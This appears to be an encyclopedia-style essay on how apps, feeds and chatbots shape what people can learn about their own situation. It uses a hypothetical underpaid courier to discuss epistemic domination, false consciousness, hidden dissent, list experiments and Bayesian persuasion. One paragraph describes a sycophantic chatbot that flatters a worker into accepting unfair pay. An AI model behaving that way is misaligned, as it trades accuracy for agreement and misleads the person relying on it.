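# Technological control of what people can perceive about their own situation

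## What it takes to recognise a fact about your own situation

Technology controls what people can perceive about their own situation when an information system, display or device determines whether they can recognise facts about it. Examples include website filters, social media feeds, work apps, chatbots and augmented-reality glasses. People have always depended on others for much of what they know about their own lives, but an employer who once pinned a wage scale to the wall can now send each worker an individual pay figure on their own screen.

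Facts about one's own situation are facts about a person's circumstances that bear on what that person should do, such as their pay, their rights, their standing with others and who is influencing them. A fact about the physical world can qualify, as the make-up of the dust in a shipyard does for the people who work there. Many of these facts are easy to miss because they are comparative. A courier can see on her phone that a delivery pays €4.20. If everyone else gets €5.25 for the same delivery, that is also a fact about her situation, but her phone does not show it.

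People disagree about which facts matter, so somebody has to judge. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) faced this problem in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* when they asked how people come to see that they have been injured. An injury the victim has not yet noticed has no clear boundary, so the researcher must borrow someone's definition of what counts as one. A workable test here is whether learning the fact would give the person a reason to act differently. This test leaves hard cases, such as a courier who rides for the exercise and does not care what she earns.

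### Five steps, and an invented courier

Felstiner and colleagues used "naming" to mean first recognising that an experience has harmed you. Blaming someone and claiming a remedy come later. They suspected that naming matters most, because the amount of conflict in a society may depend more on what people notice as an injury than on what they decide afterwards. Many conditions have to be met before a person can name an injury.

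Ines, a hypothetical courier, works for a hypothetical company whose app sets a separate price for each courier on each delivery, based on the offers that courier has accepted before. Ines accepts low offers because she has rent to pay, so the app offers her €4.20 where it offers the others €5.25. The fact for her to recognise is that she earns a fifth less for the same work. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes pay-setting by algorithm as established in app-based work, though how far any particular company tailors pay to the individual is disputed.

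Evidence of the fact has to exist, and it has to reach her. Evidence here means anything available to a person that bears on whether a claim is true, including documents, what others tell her and what she sees. In Ines's case, the company's servers hold a log of every offer, but only her own lines of it reach her phone. With a published rate per kilometre and per minute, she could check her pay using a map and a watch, but a single price for the whole job gives her nothing to check it against. Uber made a change of this kind in several European markets from 2020, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*. That page recruits drivers for a legal claim against Uber, so it gives one side's account. Technology can keep evidence from a person crudely, by blocking or deleting it, or simply by never putting it on a screen.

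Then her senses, or the display she relies on, have to present the fact correctly. The app could mislead Ines with a false figure or a true one. Suppose a panel reads "typical fee in your area: €4.25", but the average covers only the couriers whom the system has grouped with her. The arithmetic is right, yet it leads her to conclude that her pay is normal. In Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* (2026), Brahim Ben Ali, a former Uber driver from near Lille, says the app drew drivers towards areas with high prices and strong demand, but both had vanished by the time they arrived. What the app showed may have been accurate when the drivers first looked at it. Headsets and hearing devices can mislead people in the same ways by directly changing what they see and hear.

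Ines also needs the concept that a wage can be a price set for an individual worker. Without it, "slow week" and "bad luck" explain her experience well enough. The legal scholar Veena Dubal supplied this concept in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) by applying price discrimination, the practice of charging different buyers different prices, to work.

In the best-known case of a missing concept, Carmita Wood suffered what is now called sexual harassment before anyone had named it, and she could neither interpret her experience nor explain it to others. The philosopher Miranda Fricker treats her case as one of hermeneutical injustice, the wrong that people suffer when they cannot make sense of their experience because shared concepts for it are missing. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl divide the process of making sense of an experience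 into three parts. Someone has to form the concept, the wider society has to take it up, and the individual has to apply it to herself. The last part can fail even when the first two succeed. A woman may know that marking down female applicants is discrimination and still not realise that this is why nobody called her for an interview. Profiling software adds another difficulty because it often sorts people into machine-made groups that match no ordinary social category, so she may belong to a group for which no language has a word.

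The fourth requirement is that she can compare her case with others. Wood understood what had happened to her only after she spoke to Lin Farley, who ran a seminar at Cornell where students had been discussing their own experiences of unwanted advances. Those discussions led to the term "sexual harassment". Comparison came before the concept here, so the steps need not run in a fixed order. Ines's app makes comparison hard, since each offer appears on one phone for thirty seconds and then disappears. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues call this kind of isolation "epistemic fragmentation" and argue that even sophisticated consumers are vulnerable to it (*Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*). Two couriers outside the same restaurant could compare offers by holding their phones side by side, but only if the app happened to offer the order to both.

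The comparison also has to be the right one. If Ines hears that a friend made €200 more last week, the friend may have worked longer or had better streets. Ben Ali's suspicions began with this weaker sort of evidence, when he saw other drivers earning more although he spent eight or ten hours a day on the road. More than 240,000 drivers in seven European countries are now suing Uber over its pay algorithm, according to the OECD's *Uber Drivers Sue Over Harmful Algorithmic Pay System* (2026). In a statement to Michigan Public (2023), Uber said that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers". Weekly earnings cannot settle whether it does. Comparing the offers made to different drivers for the same trip at the same moment could come close, but Uber holds that data. In two cases that Milano and Prunkl discuss, scientists with data on many people made the comparison that the victims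 could not. One team found that a US health-care algorithm rated Black patients as lower-risk than equally ill white patients. Another found that Google showed fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs to users whose settings gave their gender as female.

Last, Ines has to trust the evidence and have some reason to look for it. Another courier posts a screenshot of a €5.25 offer. If Ines thinks that anyone can fake a screenshot, she learns nothing from it. The company could encourage that thought by warning about fakes, but she probably thinks so already because image-editing software exists. Felstiner and colleagues describe shipyard workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Their breathlessness was evidence of disease, but they saw no reason to look into it. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and grounds for compensation,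 only when they stopped regarding breathlessness as part of the job.

A plausible explanation, like habit, can stop people from looking further. If the app tells Ines that her offers are low because demand is low, she accepts this and goes back to work. In his 2023 book *Ignorance*, the philosopher Rik Peels lists giving people a plausible explanation among the ways to keep them ignorant, along with taking evidence away from them and bribing influential people to spread falsehoods. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on the book fairly criticises this list because every method on it would work on a perfectly rational person. Fear and fatigue also keep people from finding things out, and fatigue may matter most for a courier at the end of a ten-hour shift.

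She might ask a chatbot whether her pay is normal. Current chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that produce text. Developers first train such a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it produces more of what the raters preferred. A chatbot cannot tell Ines what the others earn unless it has access to the offers. It can still reassure her, especially if it is prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. It can also affect several steps at once, because the same answer may determine what evidence she gets, which words she has for her problem and whether she keeps looking.

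### Four ways of being in the dark

"She doesn't know" can describe several conditions, which call for different remedies. In the plainest case, Ines has wondered about her pay and has no answer. She may instead believe something false, for instance that everyone gets the same rate. Vogt and Haas, in *Ignorance and Investigation*, call this "Presumed Knowledge", because it feels like knowing. Or she may never have thought of the question. Peels divides this last condition further: some people would see the answer at once if they thought of the question, some would then need more evidence, and some lack the concepts to think of it at all.

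Being unable to find out differs in kind from the other three and can accompany any of them, since it depends on what Ines can reach, whatever she knows or thinks. Ben Ali had the question and asked Uber for all the data it held on him, but he says that the company refused or handed over only part each time. Milano and Prunkl describe three barriers between people and the profiles that companies keep on them: people may be unaware that a profile exists, they may know of it but have no access, or they may have access but be unable to interpret what they find. A person can notice the second and third barriers when she runs into them, but at the first she doesn't know there is anything to look for.

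A legal claim can fail if the claimants did not know about the alleged wrongdoing but could have found out in time. In October 2026 the High Court in London threw out a £340 million claim against Uber by 13,000 black cab drivers and two former private hire firms. They accused Uber of giving the city's transport authority misleading information to obtain its licence, which Uber denies (Koopman, 2026, *Uber beats London cabbies in £340m court battle*). The court held that the claimants, who filed in 2024, had missed the six-year limit, but it did not rule on whether Uber had broken the licensing rules. The dispute centred on whether the drivers could reasonably have uncovered the alleged wrongdoing earlier. Uber's lawyers argued that the authority's public refusal to renew the licence in 2017 had given the drivers enough information to start investigating.

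The remedies differ because someone has to start them, and whether a person does so depends on whether she sees a question to ask. A legal right to request personal data is useful to a courier who wonders about her pay. It does little for a courier who feels sure she already knows the answer, and it doesn't help one who has never thought to ask.

People who have never thought of the question are also the hardest to study, because asking them about it makes them think of it. Felstiner and colleagues saw this difficulty with sick workers, since questions about symptoms change what people notice and perhaps how they feel. They suggested working from totals where possible. Suppose 30 per cent of people who receive a certain dose of radiation will develop cancer, but only 10 per cent of an exposed group know they are ill. The difference, 20 per cent of the group, is the share who have not noticed.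 The researcher can then check whether those who do know have, say, more years of schooling than the rest. An auditor with the log from Ines's company could similarly count the couriers who earn less than others for the same work and check how many of them had ever raised it.

### Surveillance, persuasion and intent

Surveillance is learning about people. The control at issue here concerns what people can learn about themselves. Debates about privacy, as Peels (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Ignorance*, notes, are about the duty of others to stay ignorant of certain facts about your personal life. Ines's trouble is her own ignorance. In practice the two often travel together. Workers on delivery platforms must give up an immense amount of personal data just to go to work, according to Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*, an open letter that asks the companies in return for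 a public register of the algorithms they use to manage workers. Ines's app needs her record to work out how little she will accept, and it needs her not to see the other offers if she is to go on accepting it. Yet each can occur alone. A government can block a newspaper for everyone without knowing anything about a single reader, and a hidden camera may change nothing that its target sees. (That the camera is there is, of course, a fact about the target's situation.)

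Open persuasion means giving people reasons while other evidence stays available to them. If the company publishes its rates and sends out a newsletter arguing that they are fair, Ines can check the rates and reject the argument. If it sends the same newsletter but hides the rates, she can no longer test the argument. There is no clear point at which evidence becomes so hard to reach that it is no longer "available", and companies and governments have exploited this vagueness.

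A company can keep couriers from seeing its rates without anyone intending to. It might hide them on purpose because couriers had complained about them, but the hiding could also be a by-product of design, if engineers show one offer at a time because couriers read the screen in traffic. Or nobody might have planned it, if the pricing software picks up from past data that people like Ines accept less, no one at the company has looked, and a couriers' association passes on an out-of-date rate card in good faith. Harris's *Epistemic Domination* uses its title term for one party's ability to control another's evidence when the other has no matching ability. It argues that harmful control can spread through several layers of people without any of them meaning to misinform anyone, as when parents who have absorbed a falsehood pass it on to their children. Even if a regulator searched the company's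 email and found no order to hide the rates, Ines would still have no way to see them.

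## Who controls the evidence: accounts of this kind of power

The philosopher Keith Harris defines epistemic domination as the one-sided ability to control someone's evidence, whether or not the dominant party ever uses it. Ines's company would still have this ability if it published every courier's rate tomorrow, because it could take the list down the day after. Harris notes that his definition fits the republican idea of freedom, on which you are unfree as long as someone has the power to interfere with your choices, even if they like you and never interfere.

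An honest company therefore dominates its couriers as much as a dishonest one with the same app. This is why Ines might want a published rate that the company cannot withdraw, and not just a truthful one.

### Epistemic domination

Mutual control does not count as domination. Harris imagines a couple who depend on each other for information. Each could mislead the other, so each has an incentive to cooperate. Lying is also harder, because the liar's own picture of the situation comes partly from the person he is lying to. Ines supplies her company with evidence, since it records every offer she accepts or refuses, but on her own she has little control over what it learns. If all the couriers agreed to refuse anything under €5, they would control its evidence about what pay they will accept, and the imbalance would shrink a little.

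Domination comes in degrees. A teacher has less of it over a child than a parent does, because the teacher's control ends sooner and covers fewer subjects. A second source of information usually weakens control, unless whoever has control chose that source, as when parents pick a school for what it will teach. Control can also run both ways, since on some matters a parent has only the child's word. The most complete imagined case is Descartes's deceiver, who feeds a person nothing but illusions but still cannot make that person wrong about whether they exist.

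The simplest means of control is telling people things. A public figure can address millions who have no way to answer. A dominant party can also control what people hear from others. Parents do this when they choose a child's church, and governments do it when they ban newspapers, criminalize some kinds of speech or fill social media with automated accounts. A dominant party can also manipulate evidence other than testimony. Harris's mildest example is the half-eaten cookie and empty glass that parents leave out to prove that Santa came. Forged documents, deepfakes (convincing fake videos of real people) and genuine footage cut to mislead work in the same way.

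Harris is more interested in what can happen to people whose beliefs stay true than in the obvious harm of false belief. Suppose another courier tells Ines that most people get over €5, and she believes him. The company can then show her a panel giving €4.25 as the typical fee. Epistemologists call this a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the opposite. Or the company can tell her that this courier is known for making up figures. This is an undercutting defeater, because it removes her reason for the belief without giving her a reason to think it false. Either way, Ines may still believe the truth but no longer have good grounds for it, which makes it harder for her to convince a colleague or a court. Philosophers disagree about when information defeats a belief, and in particular about whether the believer has to accept the information. Harris argues that on any of the main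 views, someone who controls your evidence can cause your beliefs to be defeated.

Disorientation, the remaining harm, is not knowing whom to trust or what to believe. It can arise when several parties with different interests compete to control the same people's evidence. Some propagandists also aim to cause it, and Harris cites Russian state propaganda as an example. He worries that disorientation reinforces itself, because people who have given up on evidence may choose their views to show loyalty to a side, which makes the evidence around them worse.

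Some epistemic domination is unavoidable, and much of it does people good. Parents keep bad information from children, and specialists control most of the public's evidence about their fields. But realising that others control your evidence can disorient you, even when they are honest and well informed. Harris's example is a man who realises that he cannot assess scientific claims and begins to distrust scientists. In *On Epistemic Domination*, on the Blog of the APA, Harris suggests that scientists could reduce such distrust by working more openly and making it plain that their interests diverge, since sceptics tend to picture science as a single body with a single aim. He also observes that heavy-handed control attracts suspicion, which is why some governments prefer porous censorship, making information inconvenient to reach without blocking it. Harris offers these as plausible consequences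 and does not measure how often they occur.

### Wants, class and data

Now suppose that Ines gets the whole log of offers. She sees that she earns a fifth less than the others and thinks that this is just how work is. No one is keeping evidence from her, so Harris's account does not apply.

In *Power*, the social theorist Steven Lukes (2021) defends the view that power has a third dimension: it can shape what people notice and want, so that they never form a grievance. The first dimension is winning open conflicts, which political scientists used to focus on. Robert Dahl studied such conflicts in New Haven and found that different groups won on different issues. The second dimension comes from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who objected that a group can also win by keeping an issue off the agenda, so that nobody ever votes on it. Lukes's examples of the third include stereotypes, ideas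 of what is normal for a woman or a man, and the way news and political campaigns frame events. He quotes the sociologist Barrington Moore, who argued that every generation has to learn such attitudes afresh, because they do not persist by inertia. Moore's examples of how people have been taught them include newspapers, bribes, prison and the firing squad.

Lukes can therefore explain why someone who has all the facts still accepts her situation. But he needs a standard for calling her acceptance a product of power and not simply her opinion. He acknowledges that saying people have a "distorted" picture of themselves raises the question of what an undistorted one would be, and he thinks the answer must rest on some notion of their real interests.

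Marxists have usually drawn that notion from class. A person with false consciousness, a phrase that Friedrich Engels used and later Marxists made famous, holds beliefs that help keep her in her place. In *How Are Ideologies False?*, Leiter (2025) points out that everyone holds many false beliefs, and that an ideology is distinguished by errors that favour a dominant class at the expense of a much larger one. On his reading, Marx was mainly concerned with two such errors. People may mistake the interest of one class for everyone's interest, as peasants and urban workers did in the French Revolution when they fought for property rights and political freedoms that, according to Marx, made little difference to anyone without money or education. They may also mistake an arrangement that people made for a law of nature. Marx accused Thomas Malthus of spreading this second error by arguing that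 relief for the poor would only increase their numbers and leave them no better off. A courier who believes that "demand" sets her pay, and that nobody decided on the formula, may be making the same mistake.

Leiter's version adds that someone benefits from the false beliefs, which Harris's definition does not include. It does not explain how the beliefs spread, or why people would accept ideas that harm them when better ones are available. The usual answer is that the ruling class owns the newspapers, schools and churches. Kogelmann (2024), in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, replies that owners compete, so if many readers want criticism of the rich, some rich owner will make money by printing it.

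Kogelmann also cites studies finding that propaganda mostly hardens the views people already hold. In parts of Germany with no history of anti-Semitism, a one-standard-deviation rise in radio availability under the Nazis was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations of Jews and 45 per cent fewer letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*. Russian television increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates in Ukraine in 2014, but reduced it in precincts where they had previously won less than 30 per cent. Access to Fox News in 2000 raised support for George W. Bush by 2.6 per cent among Republicans and lowered it by 0.5 per cent among Democrats.

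He concludes that the oppressed must in some way want to hold the belief. It may protect their self-respect, as when a woman who gave up her career comes to think that her proper place was always at home. It may also keep them working towards whatever success is open to them. Kogelmann points to surveys in which 29 per cent of Americans and 60 per cent of Europeans say that the poor are trapped in poverty, although social mobility differs little between the two continents.

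This is a good argument about worldviews but a much weaker one about particular facts. Any publisher can print an attack on the gig economy, but only Ines's company has the log of offers, so no competitor can sell her a copy. The propaganda studies have a similar limit. They measure how people respond to an added message, which a hostile listener can discount, whereas it is hard for people to discount a figure they were never shown.

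The business scholar Shoshana Zuboff uses "epistemic inequality" to mean unequal access to learning, imposed by hidden systems that capture and analyse information. She applies the term above all to the gap between what people can know and what companies can know about them. She asks who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. Her leading example is Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer who had lost his home to foreclosure. Years after he had settled the matter, a Google search for his name still brought up the foreclosure notice. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice upheld his right to have the link removed. Google's Eric Schmidt described the case as a collision between a right to be forgotten and a right to know. Zuboff argues that the court was deciding whether Costeja González or Google held the right to know about his past.

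Costeja González knew about his own foreclosure, so his case concerned what strangers could learn about him, not what he could recognise. Ines's case involves both. Her company has an estimate of the lowest fee she will take, which she may not know herself, and uses it against her. Harris's definition misses this because it covers the evidence that reaches her, not what others learn about her. Zuboff also describes a commercial motive. Companies profit from predicting what people will do, and she holds that they design their systems to keep people from noticing. None of these accounts treats missing concepts, the subject of Fricker's work on hermeneutical injustice, as a distinct problem, though Lukes comes close.

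### Seeing clearly and staying silent

Perhaps the people these theories describe as deceived are only being careful. Lukes tests his whole view against the political scientist James Scott's version of this objection, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). The book opens with an Ethiopian proverb in which a peasant bows deeply to a great lord and silently farts. Scott drew mainly on slavery, serfdom, untouchability, colonial rule and prisons. He found that subordinates defer to their masters in public and even praise them, so a historian who reads only the public record will conclude that they consented. Out of their masters' hearing they say something else, which Scott called the "hidden transcript". He found it in slave quarters and taverns, in tales of bandit heroes, in jokes, and in prophecies of a world turned upside down.

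Scott distinguished two versions of false consciousness and rejected both. In the thick version, people believe in the values that justify their subordination, while in the thin version they only think it is inevitable. Against the thin version, he observed that slaves and peasants rose up fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful.

Lukes suspects that Scott's cases favour Scott's own thesis, and this seems right. The people in Scott's evidence could see the relevant facts, as a slave can see that she is not free, and they had quarters and taverns where they could compare notes. Couriers who work alone, each with a different offer on her phone, may distrust the company and still not know what it pays the others. Scott's objection therefore weakens Lukes's and the Marxists' claims about what people accept more than it weakens Harris's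 and Zuboff's claims about what people can find out.

Lukes also distinguishes two things that Scott conflates: a historical finding about slaves and serfs, and a rule of assuming that subordinates comply for tactical reasons, not because they consent. Anyone who follows this rule will find concealed resistance in every society they study, even one where there is none.

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) showed how a government can seem unshakeable and then lose its support after some trivial event makes the opposition look slightly larger. People who dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak, which Kuran called preference falsification. In an invented example, ten couriers all think their pay is unfair, but nobody complains. One will complain openly once one other person has, the next once two people have, and so on up to the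 tenth, who waits for ten. Then a newcomer who doesn't know that the couriers keep quiet speaks up. The first courier joins her, then the second, and soon all eleven are complaining, although none of them has changed her mind about the pay.

Before the newcomer arrived, each courier knew her own opinion but not that the other nine shared it, so she was missing a fact about her own situation. Kuran made the same point about the revolutions of 1989 in his 1991 article *Now out of Never*. He argued that East Europeans, by hiding their antipathy, misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. A person who stays silent withholds evidence from everyone else, so silence and ignorance are not really rival explanations.

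### Measuring what people will not say

Researchers who suspect that people are hiding an opinion often use a list experiment. They randomly split a sample in half, then give one half a short list of harmless items and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one. They ask each person how many items they agree with, but not which ones. No single answer reveals whether that person agrees with the sensitive item, but the difference between the two halves' averages is the share of people who do.

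In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) report a series of list experiments on Russian national samples of about 1,600 people. In January 2015 the short list named three politicians, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and respondents supported 1.11 of them on average. With Vladimir Putin added, the average was 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that about 81 per cent supported Putin, compared with 86 per cent when interviewers asked directly. The method is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 91 per cent, so this result gave little sign that people were lying.

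By June 2021 the gap had grown to 23 points, which could reflect much hidden opposition. But the team had also run placebo lists, adding names that Russians had no obvious reason to fear supporting or rejecting: Cuban leader Fidel Castro, long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Communist candidate Pavel Grudinin.

| Person and survey | Support when asked outright | Support estimated from lists | Difference in points |
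|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | −5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | −9 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | −22 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% | −23 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | −22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | −12 |

Russians are unlikely to be as afraid of disowning Brezhnev as of disowning Putin. Frye and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that people undercount when a list gets longer, an effect they call artificial deflation. On balance, they judge that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some concealment. The figures for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader the authorities had arrested that January, are hard to interpret. If people were hiding support for him, the lists should have shown more of it, but undercounting may have cancelled the difference.

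Surveys in China in 2020 gave a stronger sign of concealment. About 94 per cent of respondents supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, and list experiments put support at 65 to 70 per cent. Undercounting on the Russian scale could account for most of that gap. But undercounting lowers list estimates, so it cannot explain why the list figure for fear was higher than the direct one. Nearly 40 per cent of all respondents agreed on the lists that fear of the consequences kept them from protesting, while only 8 per cent of those unwilling to protest gave fear as the reason when asked directly.

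None of this would reveal what people fail to recognise. If Ines has no idea that others earn more, she will honestly leave "I earn less than others for the same job" out of her count, however anonymous the survey. To detect this, a researcher has to change what people know as well as what they can safely say. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues did both in Russia in *Endogenous Popularity* (2022). They varied what respondents heard about Putin's popularity and used list experiments to tell whether the news changed people's minds or only what they were willing to admit. The journal version (2024), which draws on four surveys, reports that such information significantly changed support for Putin, and the list experiments indicated that the change was sincere.

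The same design would work for the couriers. Researchers could give half of them the full log of offers, then ask some in each half directly whether their pay is unfair and ask the others the same question as one item in a list. If the lists show more discontent than the direct answers among couriers who have not seen the log, some couriers were hiding their discontent. If seeing the log raises discontent on the lists, some had not known what it shows. Both may be true, and the survey would need a placebo item to catch undercounting. Private group chats would also help, since they are the couriers' closest equivalent to Scott's taverns. Where no experiment is possible, researchers usually compare a person's answers to sensitive and harmless questions, but they rely on their own judgement to choose the questions. *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* (Baik and Shen, 2025) proposes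 using a statistical model to sort respondents by their patterns of answers, which can point to possible concealment but does not show what anyone privately believes.

### Intent, and who may judge

Of these theorists, only Zuboff puts much weight on anyone's plans. Harris calls domination "malignant" only when someone intends it to do harm, but still counts the rest as domination. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) draws a similar distinction for AI, using the example of Claire, who grew up among racists and has since learned that science does not support what they taught her. A propagandist who uses AI to target her with racist messages is manipulating her on purpose. But it also becomes harder to change her mind, even if nobody intends this, when a feed shows her only people who agree with her or a system readily offers her correlations between skin colour and success without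 saying what causes them.

Control can be unintentional, but someone must still have it. Even if no one at Ines's company has checked what its pricing software is doing, the company can check, and it can change what she sees. That is enough to meet Harris's definition. When nobody could change what people see, as with a disease that no one yet knows how to detect, people are ignorant but no one has power over them. Intent matters mainly for blame, though hidden manipulation raises problems of its own.

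History gives reason for caution about who is entitled to say that a person has misperceived her own situation. Lukes rejects the habit, familiar from communism, of inferring people's "real interests" from their class and calling it false consciousness when they disagree. Anyone can also make this accusation. Leiter observes that the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and the Marxists both say that an American elite passes off its own interests as everyone's. Carlson means cosmopolitan liberals, while the Marxists mean the owners of capital, and we can't tell which of them is right from the form of the accusation.

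Anyone who has the log can check whether the others get €5.25 where Ines gets €4.20, and her opinion of the company does not affect the answer. Whether the difference is bad for her is a separate question, which depends on what an interest is. Some economists identify people's interests with whatever their choices reveal, which would mean that Ines cannot be wrong about hers. Leiter rejects this because choices depend on what a person knows. If interests depend on desires at all, he thinks it more plausible that they are what she would want under better conditions, such as being properly informed. He attributes to Marx an objective view, on which her interests include food, shelter, leisure and meaningful work whether she wants them or not.

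The informed-desire view is practical for facts about pay, prices or rights, because one can show Ines the log and ask her. It lets her decide, and it fits the test of whether learning a fact would give her a reason to act differently. It works less well where people have adjusted their wants to a bad situation. Lukes cites Martha Nussbaum's report of Indian widows who had come to see themselves only as daughters, mothers, wives and widows. Showing them a document might change very little. Kogelmann adds that criticising a belief that helps someone bear her life may harm her. If Ines reads the log and still doesn't mind, Harris has no remaining objection on her behalf. Lukes would want to know how she came to expect so little, though he concedes that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about the answer.

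## How selected information changes what a careful person concludes

Suppose Ines does care whether her pay is fair and reasons without mistakes. Her company can still affect what she concludes by deciding how much she learns. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. In a review of the field, Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and limits the theory to people who understand where their information comes from and respond to it rationally.

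*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard model, in which a sender and a receiver start with the same estimate, called the prior, of how likely each possible state of affairs is. Before learning the truth, the sender chooses a rule that fixes how likely each message is in each state. The sender cannot later change the rule or the message it produces, a restriction economists call commitment. A message whose probability depends on the true state is called a signal. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message and updates her estimate.

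In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must report everything they reveal to a judge. The judge initially believes there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty, and will convict if that probability reaches 0.5 or more.

### Keeping a worker who would otherwise leave

Ines is deciding whether to stay with her company. Suppose the company either pays all its couriers fairly or underpays all of them. She thinks the pay is fair with probability 0.3, and she will stay if that probability is at least 0.5. If the company tells her nothing, she leaves. If it shows her its pay records, she stays only when the pay is fair, which has probability 0.3.

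The company wants her to stay either way. It adds a panel to the app that always reads "fair" when the pay is fair. When the pay is unfair, the panel reads "fair" with probability 3/7 and "unfair" with probability 4/7. Ines knows all this. Bayes' theorem gives her new belief in a state ω after a message s:

$$\mu_s(\omega)=\frac{\pi(s\mid\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\pi(s\mid\omega')\,\mu_0(\omega')}$$

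Here μ₀ is the prior and π(s | ω) is the probability of the message in that state. When the panel reads "fair", the calculation is

$$\frac{1\times0.3}{1\times0.3+\tfrac{3}{7}\times0.7}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5$$

so she stays. It may help to picture 100 companies that all use this rule. Thirty pay fairly, and all thirty display "fair". Of the seventy that underpay, thirty also display "fair". A courier who sees the word is at one of sixty companies, half of which pay fairly. Ines therefore stays 60 per cent of the time, although she knows that 70 per cent of such companies underpay and that this one designed the panel to keep her.

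Her possible beliefs, weighted by how often each arises, must average to the prior: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The company therefore cannot make her more optimistic on average. But Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' theorem imposes no other limit, so the company can produce any spread of beliefs that averages 0.3. It benefits because her decision changes only at 0.5. She would leave at either 0.3 or 0, so the company loses nothing by sometimes telling her that her pay is unfair, and doing so makes the word "fair" credible the rest of the time.

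The panel does not make Ines right more often. If she had left without looking at it, she would have been right 70 per cent of the time. With the panel, she is right on the 40 occasions in 100 when it reads "unfair" and on half of the other 60, which also makes 70. But the rule leaves her only just convinced, so a little outside evidence can change her mind. If she hears a rumour that circulates 60 per cent of the time when pay is unfair and 40 per cent of the time when it is fair, her belief that pay is fair drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and she leaves, so a company that expects rumours has to make its panel more accurate.

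A courier who takes every "fair" at face value is easier to keep, because she will stay even if the company always displays it. Ines would learn nothing from a panel that never changes, and she would leave. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender with less power to commit never does better than one with full commitment, so 60 per cent is the most the company can achieve through communication alone with someone who knows its rule and starts from the right prior. If it keeps more people than that, some of them are making a mistake or lack information they need.

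### Two couriers compare their screens

A second courier, Omar, works for the same company, and his pay is fair exactly when hers is. The company draws his message separately, by the same rule. If they compare screens and either one reads "unfair", both couriers know that pay is unfair, because the company never displays that word when pay is fair. Both screens read "fair" whenever pay is fair, and with probability 3/7 × 3/7 when it is not. This happens about 43 per cent of the time overall, and the couriers should then put the probability that pay is fair at 0.7. If ten couriers compared screens and all ten read "fair", they would be right to be almost certain that pay is fair.

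The company can respond by sending everyone the same message, so that Ines learns nothing new from Omar's screen. Or, if it knows that couriers compare in pairs, it can keep drawing each courier's message separately but raise the chance of a false "fair" message from 3/7 to about 0.65. Both couriers in a pair then get a false "fair" message as often as a single courier did before. In the table, a right decision means staying when the pay is fair and leaving when it is not.

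| Situation | Couriers stay | Pay is fair when they stay | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | – | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 3/7 rule, one careful courier | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Always "fair", taken at face value | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 3/7 rule, two compare separate draws | 43% | 70% | 87% |
| Same message to both, two compare | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 3/7 raised to 0.65, two compare separate draws | 60% | 50% | 70% |

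Comparing messages therefore protects the couriers when the messages carry separate information and the company has not planned for them to compare. It can also do harm. If Ines and Omar believe the company drew their messages separately, but it sent one message twice, they will put the chance of fair pay at 0.7 instead of 0.5.

If the company plans for couriers to compare screens but cannot tell which of them will, it can lose those who don't. Under the 0.65 rule, a courier who knows the rule but sees only her own screen assigns "fair" a probability of 0.4 and leaves. Sending everyone the same message avoids this problem and, in this example, leaves the company no worse off.

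However, senders have reasons to tell people different things, and when they do, they lose more if those people compare messages. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives the example of a seller who advertises to three buyers. One will buy on any recommendation, one is moderately cautious and one is extremely sceptical. When the product is good, the seller recommends it to all three. When it is bad, the seller keeps the sceptic's trust by almost never recommending it to her, but still recommends it to one or both of the others. If the sceptic posts her message online, the other two know that the product is bad, and the seller's expected profit from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to 0.002, where each sale brings in 1.

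A seller who expects one leak can recover some of this loss by randomly sending negative messages even when the product is good, so that a leaked one no longer proves the product is bad. The expected profit is then about 0.22. A courier who posts a screenshot will therefore do more damage to a company that expected no leaks than to one that added some noise to its messages.

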